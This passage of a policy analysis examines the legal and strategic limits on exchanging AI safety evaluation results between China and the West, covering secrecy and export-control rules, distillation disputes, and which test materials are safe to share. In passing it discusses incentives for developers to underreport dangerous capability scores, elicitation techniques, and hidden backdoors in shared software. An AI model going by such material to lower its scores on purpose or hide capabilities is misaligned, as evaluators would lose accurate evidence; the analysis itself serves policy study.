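The secrecy laws are harder to apply because their terms are broad. Article 13 of the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense. Article 64 adds "work secrets", which are less sensitive but still restricted, and a state research institute is likely to have some. Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law also covers other documents and data concerning "national security and interests", even if nobody has marked them secret. An unpublished finding that a leading Chinese model can attack a power grid could fall under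 any of these provisions. The evaluator cannot reliably tell alone whether it does, so the safest course is to get the employer's approval and then publish.

Separate rules have covered software flaws since September 2021. Under Article 7, a company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Article 9 forbids telling foreigners other than the product's maker about undisclosed flaws. If MiniMax's M4 finds an unknown flaw in an American company's program, MiniMax can tell that company but not CAISI or UK AISI. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product", or who the maker is when hundreds of volunteers wrote the code.

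### What the October 2026 export controls cover

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Announcement No. 48 (2026) invited comments until November 15 and required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. Exporters must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient and the purpose. The requirement also covers transfers already under way.

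The proposals would amend an existing catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, while restricted ones go through a review that the catalogue doesn't explain, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table shows the entries and exemptions most relevant to testing, drawn from the announcement, the commerce ministry's answers to reporters and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

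| What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Prohibited |
| Technology for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| Core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models | Restricted |
| Releasing AI technology as open source, joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards | Automatic license |
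| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |
| Use of a model through an API, website or app | Not covered |

None of these entries mentions evaluation data, and a hacking score isn't a technology for finding flaws. But a good cyber test comes with agent software, prompts and tools that help a model find flaws. The commerce ministry could therefore treat the package as restricted technology, even though its author considers it an evaluation method. The final rules should settle whether such packages are restricted, because cyber tests are the tests Chinese and Western evaluators could compare most easily.

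The controls leave open weights mostly unrestricted. They do not cover models that are already public. Releasing a new model that contains restricted technology would require a license, but the ministry promises to grant one almost as soon as the developer applies. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a state-media commentary account, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. Concordia AI likewise headlined its October 29 brief "not the end of open weight".

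The automatic license still gives Beijing a chance to intervene before a model is released. Officials could ask for capability tests at that stage, although the ministry hasn't proposed it, or they could stop issuing the licenses automatically. In July, Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). It is harder to say what would happen to an open model that is very good at writing malicious code, because the exemption for open source favors its release but the ban on malicious-code technology weighs against it.

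Closed models face tighter limits. According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a model's core technology is restricted if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba would probably need a license to give the model's weights to a foreign tester.

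The third criterion would bring a model's technology under the controls if the model ranked highly, so a developer that wants to sell that technology abroad has a reason to avoid high scores. Rong doesn't explain which ranking would count.

The draft also sets numerical thresholds for agents. One covers planning technology that breaks a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success on the subtasks. Chinese officials are evidently willing to write capability scores into law. But these scores identify commercially and strategically valuable technology, and an agent could reach them without being able to hack anything.

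### Accusations of copying

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025 of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of doing the same with Anthropic's models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

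An honest evaluation of a closed model can look to its developer like an attempt to collect training data, since both involve opening an account, sending thousands of difficult prompts and saving the answers. A Chinese laboratory that tests an American model this way may have its account blocked, and some American developers don't serve customers in China at all. The full transcripts can also be used as training data. In a joint test of open-weight models, it is good practice for both sides to keep the full answers, but an American developer is unlikely to allow this for a closed model. The tester could instead send scores and verdicts, and let an auditor chosen by the developer check a sample of the transcripts.

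Proposals to punish distillation with sanctions and Entity List designations could make it harder to exchange test results. If Washington adopted them, the restrictions that cover unpublished advice to Z.ai could extend to most of China's leading developers. Lawfare, which describes the proposals, argues that tighter controls would only deepen Chinese companies' dependence on their government.

### Chips and careers

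Chip restrictions strain relations even where they don't directly limit the sharing of test results. By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had eased controls on some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was holding up purchases, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. A month before the Shenzhen summit, Rong described American restrictions as tightening again and spreading through the whole supply chain, with case-by-case reviews of chips made for China and plans to limit imports of Chinese server parts. The Asia Society found that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance. The dispute also gives Chinese evaluators a reason to withhold a high hacking score, since American officials could use the score to argue for tighter controls.

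Individuals run larger risks than their institutions. In August 2026, the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit all their cooperation with organizations on its "1286 list", according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. The list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to research security. A professor may have to explain a joint test to an auditor even if it broke no law. Someone who willfully violates US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

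Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners carries five to ten years in prison in ordinary cases and up to life in the most serious. RANE reported that officials had also discussed making leaks of proprietary model technology an offense under the National Security Law. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model would be an obvious suspect if the model's details appeared abroad.

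Working through a third country doesn't remove these risks. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale. A test result is worth far less than a company, but evaluators who plan to exchange technology through a host in Singapore should ask the Chinese government first.

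Exchanging test results has some political support in China. Yuyuan Tantian argued that safety testing takes far fewer resources than training a frontier model, and that others must be able to verify risk assessments independently. The ministry's automatic licenses for joint research and standards work are another sign of support. The ministry has also promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization extra help with sharing technology and writing rules, so a developing country that joined may get Chinese test methods more easily than Britain or the United States. The organization had 29 founding members in July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

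### Four cases

In the table, "clear" means the sender needs no permission, "uncertain" means that whether the sender needs permission depends on the content or the recipient, and "barred" means the sender may not proceed without a license or other official approval.

| Case | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark score | Clear: EAR section 734.7 | Clear: cross-border data provisions, Articles 2 and 3 |
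| Unpublished test method | Uncertain: EAR entry 4E001; section 744.11 for listed recipients | Uncertain: draft catalogue, discovery of software flaws |
| Private hazardous questions, with answers | Barred: EAR entry 1E001, or Executive Order 13526 if classified | Uncertain now: State Secrets Law, Article 13. Barred under the draft catalogue's pathogen entry |
| Urgent warning about one model | Clear for the bare fact; uncertain for details: EAR section 744.11 | Uncertain: Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4; vulnerability rules, Article 9 |

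A published score is easy to share as long as the sender adds nothing unpublished. If Z.ai writes to CAISI about the GLM-5.2 score and a CAISI employee replies with unpublished advice on the test setup, the reply needs its own legal review. CAISI can avoid this by posting the advice on its website instead.

Publishing a test method also removes most of the barriers to sharing it. A Chinese laboratory can already use Inspect because UK AISI publishes it. Evaluators could publish the rules and settings of a hacking test and keep only the exploit tools private. A Chinese laboratory might also qualify for the automatic license for joint research, but it should ask the commerce ministry whether the test counts as technology for discovering flaws.

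The hazardous set might contain 200 questions about making a virus spread more easily, with unpublished answers from scientists. Deleting the answers may not make the set safe to share, since a well-designed question can reveal which method works. With an open-weight model, American testers can run the questions on their own computers and share only the score. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, they would have to send the questions to Alibaba's servers, which could be an illegal export. American testers therefore can't run some of the most important biology tests on closed Chinese models unless they get a license or the developer lets them run the model on a machine they control.

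Urgent warnings most need a better rule. Suppose an American tester discovers that an unreleased Z.ai model can take over hospital networks. The tester can tell Z.ai that much, provided the finding isn't classified and no contract forbids it. Z.ai will then ask how the attack works. Entry 4E001 exempts disclosures of software flaws to those responsible for repairing them, but the exemption removes only that entry's control. The details could still count as EAR99, and because Z.ai is on the Entity List, the tester would then need a license that the department presumes it will refuse.

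In 2020 the Commerce Department gave American companies a standing authorization to share information about certain security flaws with Huawei, which was also on the Entity List. It could write the same kind of authorization for AI warnings, limited to what a developer needs to confirm and fix the danger.

A Chinese laboratory could warn an American software company about a flaw, but it would need official approval to send CAISI the same details. The two governments could give that approval in advance for warnings sent through their incident channel.

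## Deciding whether engagement serves Western security and what to share

Even when an American or British evaluator can legally send something to China, their government still has to decide whether sending it makes the West safer. Much of the disagreement comes from treating every exchange alike. Agreeing on a definition of "loss of control" reveals almost nothing, but sharing a technique that doubles a model's hacking score could help a rival build a better weapon.

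### Why help China test its models?

A Western government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Only the developer and Beijing can act before release, so Western security depends partly on how well they test the model.

Some Chinese developers now describe the problem similarly. Zhao (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, reported on a discussion at the World Internet Conference, an annual forum in Wuzhen, China. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen language models, said developers can't withdraw an open model once it has spread and outsiders can get around its guardrails. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said closed models also carry risks, but open release could increase those risks. Gao added that colleagues were limiting some abilities of the company's open models.

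Criminals and terrorists who misuse such models could harm both countries. Even Chris McGuire, a leading skeptic of talks, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a biological weapon developed with AI could be catastrophic for both the United States and China, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

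It is less clear how strongly Beijing feels this threat. In a May 2026 conversation on ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Chinese officials worry less about AI-made bioweapons because they don't see their country as a target of foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, disagreed. He thought the Party plans for the worst more than almost any other government, and that it has little concern because it assumes AI adds little to what attackers can already do. If Gewirtz is right, a test result that convincingly shows how much AI adds could change minds in Beijing.

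Sheehan mainly argues that the United States should help Chinese laboratories get better at testing models for their own country's security, since their testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the American level. This argument doesn't require China to share Western fears. The host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that if China is nine months behind, a Chinese laboratory will have a model like Anthropic's Mythos in nine months, and criminals anywhere might use it. On one test of building exploits, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it.

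A better test lowers risk only if a bad result changes what the developer does. The evidence is encouraging for cyberattacks. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai delayed a release, Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability and MiniMax kept some abilities out of its public version. No Chinese developer has publicly taken any of these steps because of a biology result, so the benefit of better biology tests is more speculative.

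### What could go wrong

The most serious technical objection is that learning to test for an ability can help someone build it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen.

Elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, are one way that evaluation work can lead to better models. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Developers then built the same instruction into some of their products.

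The other is measurement. A developer that wants a model to be good at hacking can run a good hacking test after each training change and keep the changes that raise the score.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes between spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous AI and accidentally revealing what one's own AI can do. For example, if an American mentions that an unreleased model broke into a bank's test network, the Chinese participants don't learn how to hack, but they do learn what the laboratory has achieved, and may decide to increase their own efforts.

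A second objection is that Beijing, as McGuire believes, sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. Many Chinese observers suspect that Washington uses safety to keep its lead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange testing methods but also fears that "AI security" could become an excuse to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of researchers, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that China's foreign ministry pushed back in September 2026 against American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned of "fear-mongering".

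Both suspicions have some basis. Chinese officials used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls, and CAISI's mandate includes securing American dominance of standards. But neither side has to give up its suspicion before they exchange anything. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has lasted so long because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

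McGuire's third objection is that nobody could verify an agreement on AI safety and that China would be unlikely to keep it. An earlier cyber pledge, not to hack companies to give one's own firms a competitive advantage, is a discouraging precedent. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that the pledge depended on a government's "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge.

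This objection is strong against a promise not to develop a dangerous ability, because a company could keep a model with that ability secret. It is much weaker against an exchange of test methods, which involves no promises. A reported score for an open-weight model is also easy to check, since anyone can download the model and repeat the test. Verification is hardest for models that foreign testers can't obtain, like the original version of MiniMax's M4.

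### Two arguments from American leadership

McGuire and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both start from the American lead in AI but reach different conclusions.

McGuire wants talks that deal only with safety, combined with "maximum pressure" on China's access to American chips and chipmaking technology. He put the American lead at eight months and thought much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. In his view, a gap that large would make Beijing see American AI as a threat and want limits on it. Beijing would then accept limits on its own AI, and keep to them for fear that Washington would use its superior models to detect any cheating.

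McGuire's own history gives reason to doubt this. He attributes the first substantive US-Soviet nuclear agreements, in 1963, to fear caused by the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, not to a widening technological gap. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms talks helped cause the Soviet Union's decline. Strategists who believe that would probably advise against making concessions from an even weaker position.

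The better argument for his policy is that a longer lead gives defenders more time. If American companies use a new model to find and repair software flaws, having 18 months before an open-weight model matches its skills is much safer than having eight. This benefit wouldn't depend on any agreement with Beijing. But export controls would have to slow Chinese models' progress in hacking specifically, where the gap on some tests has been shorter than eight months.

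Bessent thinks the US lead in AI makes it safe to talk to China. In September he told Axios that the United States "remains the leader in AI", Curi and Caputo reported. He said it was open to discussing shared risks and ways of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", and he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. In his November speech he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times, but he still expected them to exchange testing practices.

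The weakness of this position is that it depends on who is ahead. If Chinese models caught up with American ones, Bessent would have less reason to talk, yet Americans would have more to fear from a poorly tested Chinese release. Being ahead may be a good reason to keep some techniques secret, but a common way of reporting results is useful whoever leads.

### What talks, contact and pressure have changed

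Little followed the 2024 Geneva talks apart from the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. McGuire considers that agreement a special case. He can't think of another military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

McGuire recalls that Washington sent leading technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The complaints are undisputed, but the Chinese delegation also included officials from the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Former officials also disagree about who wanted the talks. McGuire writes that China had long sought such a dialogue, but Gewirtz, who served in the same administration, remembers the Americans pushing hard and Beijing giving them "a cold shoulder" until it realized that talking had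 little downside. Beijing should have needed less persuading if it had seen the talks mainly as a way to obtain technology.

Chinese testing changed more during the two years without talks than it had as a result of earlier talks. In that time, Shanghai AI Laboratory published its frontier risk framework and CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. Sheehan attributes the growing official interest largely to the technology itself, and partly to Chinese groups that brought the risks to the leadership's attention. So foreign governments don't deserve much credit for the change.

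Foreign publications seem to have had more influence on how Chinese organizations work. The Chinese industry commitments follow the Seoul text, Shanghai AI Laboratory uses British testing software, and DeepSeek's list of risks resembles the EU's. None of this required a meeting between governments, which is a good argument for publishing test methods rather than sharing them privately.

Adopting a text doesn't guarantee the practice, however, as the poor record of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul shows.

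There is even less evidence that pressure has improved Chinese testing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Beijing has not offered safety concessions in return. McGuire could fairly reply that nobody has tried maximum pressure yet, because Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services. So far, pressure has given Chinese laboratories an excuse to test less and a reason to hide alarming scores.

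### Ranking what the two sides could share

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most careful public analysis of which safety research rivals can do together. They ask whether cooperation would:

- advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere
- help the rival more than oneself
- expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

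"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals could work together more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Some of the researchers who wrote it work for organizations that promote dialogue with China, including the Safe AI Forum, so they have a stake in cooperation. But they also explain the risks of cooperating in each area.

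"Evaluations" is also too broad a category for deciding what to share. Bucknall and colleagues consider general testing software safe enough to share but call elicitation techniques "particularly sensitive". They didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The table extends their reasoning to six kinds of material, and both sets of ranks are judgments rather than measurements.

| Material | Safety benefit (1 = greatest) | Risk of leaking capability (1 = least) | What a Western tester could share |
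|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 6 | 1 | Everything |
| Reporting formats | 4 | 2 | Everything |
| Results | 1 | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty and the release decision |
| Test methods | 2 | 4 | Rules, scoring and general software |
| Hazardous test items | 5 | 5 | The topics and the number of questions |
| Elicitation techniques | 3 | 6 | Published techniques and the amount of effort spent |

**Definitions** rank last for benefit because agreeing on what "self-replication" means doesn't show whether any model can do it. But the other exchanges depend on shared definitions, and agreeing on them has almost no downside, so it makes sense to start there. Common definitions would also have spared readers some confusion over the conflicting Chinese and British findings on self-replication.

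**Reporting formats** contain no knowledge about weapons. One political danger is that governments and companies sometimes use standards to favor their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of the standards process as the exception, and a format that applies equally to every developer leaves little room for it.

**Results** bring the greatest benefit because they can change a decision. If Z.ai learned before release that a British team had used its model to take over a hospital network, it could hold back the weights. A score reveals that the attack is possible without explaining how to carry it out. Revealing that about an unreleased American model might be the kind of disclosure Guest and Williams warn about. A Western tester gives away much less by sharing results on a published Chinese model, because the rival already has the weights.

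The level of detail in what is shared also matters. The Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory but limits the resolution of the sensors. Bucknall and colleagues use this limit as a model for verification, and it would suit test results too. Both sides could agree in advance to exchange scores to a certain level of detail and leave out the logs of successful attacks.

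**Test methods** need to be judged part by part. The scoring rules for a hacking test and the software that runs it are fairly safe to share, and much of this is already public. A tool that helps the model find flaws is riskier because it is part of the attack. The simulated network can also be a problem if it copies a real one. For example, a test based on an American water company's computers would show a rival where that company is weak. A fictional network avoids this and is just as useful for comparing models.

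Sheehan also recommends sharing "relatively high-level information" about testing, though he admits that evaluators disagree about how much detail is dangerous to share. A reasonable limit is to share what another laboratory needs to judge whether a test was fair, but withhold anything that would help that laboratory make its model better at the tested task.

**Hazardous test items** include unpublished questions about making a pathogen more contagious. Sharing them improves safety less than it first appears, because Chinese biologists can write their own. A leak could cause harm for decades, whereas a software flaw is much less useful to attackers once someone fixes it. Testers don't need to exchange the items to compare open-weight models, because each side can run its own questions and publish only the scores. For closed models, Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure test environments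 that keep the questions private.

**Elicitation techniques** are the most difficult case, because Chinese testers might learn a lot from them. Without good elicitation, a test can make a dangerous model look safe. But the same technique may work in many domains, including military ones.

A Western tester could still warn a Chinese colleague that a test was too weak. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese laboratory reports that an open-weight model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a Western laboratory gets 45% from the same model on the same tasks. Publishing the 45% result, with the number of attempts and the computing power used, would show the Chinese testers that they could get more out of the model without revealing how. It would also alert attackers to the model's ability, so if a model isn't public yet, the Western laboratory should warn the developer before publishing.

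Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. This is a good precedent for sharing reporting formats and incident procedures. It is a poor one for sharing elicitation techniques, which can help a rival get more capability out of its models, whereas permissive action links don't make weapons more powerful.

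Western testers would also benefit from an exchange, because they have little experience with Chinese-language jailbreaks and automatic judges have made many errors on answers in Mandarin. Bucknall and colleagues think multilingual evaluation could benefit especially from international cooperation. An exchange that brought in Chinese graders and Chinese results on loss of control would be worthwhile even if the West shared only material it had already published.

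### Published proposals for common testing

The most ambitious Chinese-led proposal comes from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) calls for a system centered on the United Nations. Countries would regularly test frontier models together and publish the results. They would also build shared testing platforms, benchmark datasets and a library of risk assessment tools. The major economies would begin accepting one another's test results and certificates in high-risk areas.

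The proposal's contributors give it some practical weight. They include staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the work. But the organizations that would have to share the most, Western government testers and the leading American developers, didn't help write it.

Zeng and colleagues are right that current joint tests involve too few countries. A UN-wide system would fix that but make secrecy much harder. Nearly 200 governments could safely use a common library of testing software, but giving them all access to a dataset of biology questions would create a serious risk of leaks. The proposal doesn't explain which parts of the toolbox would stay private or who would guard them.

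It also includes international coordination on computing power and chips. Washington would probably see this as an attempt to loosen its export controls, and McGuire wants to keep that subject out of safety talks. The testing proposals would have a better chance on their own.

Beijing's support for them is uncertain. The Cyberspace Administration of China organizes the conference, so the conference's experts have a route to the country's main AI regulator. But AI Safety in China noted that official accounts of the 2025 opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss AI safety. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the committee gathered more than 50 experts in March 2026 to discuss the outline of another report, on frontier AI risks.

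The 2026 conference gave AI much more attention. It issued an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals, some about security and trustworthiness, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). The newspaper's summary doesn't mention common tests. But Zeng Yi, who heads the expert committee, told the Chinese news site Guangming Online that countries should have a way to tell each other about safety incidents, so that each doesn't have to "reinvent the wheel" in building its guardrails. This is a smaller and more realistic request than a UN testing system.

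Western proposals tend to start smaller. ChinaTalk recommends that the two governments choose one or two manageable subjects and perhaps set up a working group, as they did for nuclear command in 2024. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and sets aside subjects that are too sensitive. This is a sensible way to find topics for a first meeting, but it would probably miss some of the most valuable ones, because governments are least willing to write about the tests that matter most for security.

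Chinese researchers have also made modest suggestions. Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* presents Tsinghua University researchers' view that the most productive subjects lie outside defense and include using AI against crime and terrorism. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared. McGuire also wants narrow talks, but would combine them with pressure that Xiao would surely oppose. A working group on how to test whether a model helps criminals break into company networks would fit all three descriptions, and could begin with methods both sides have already published.
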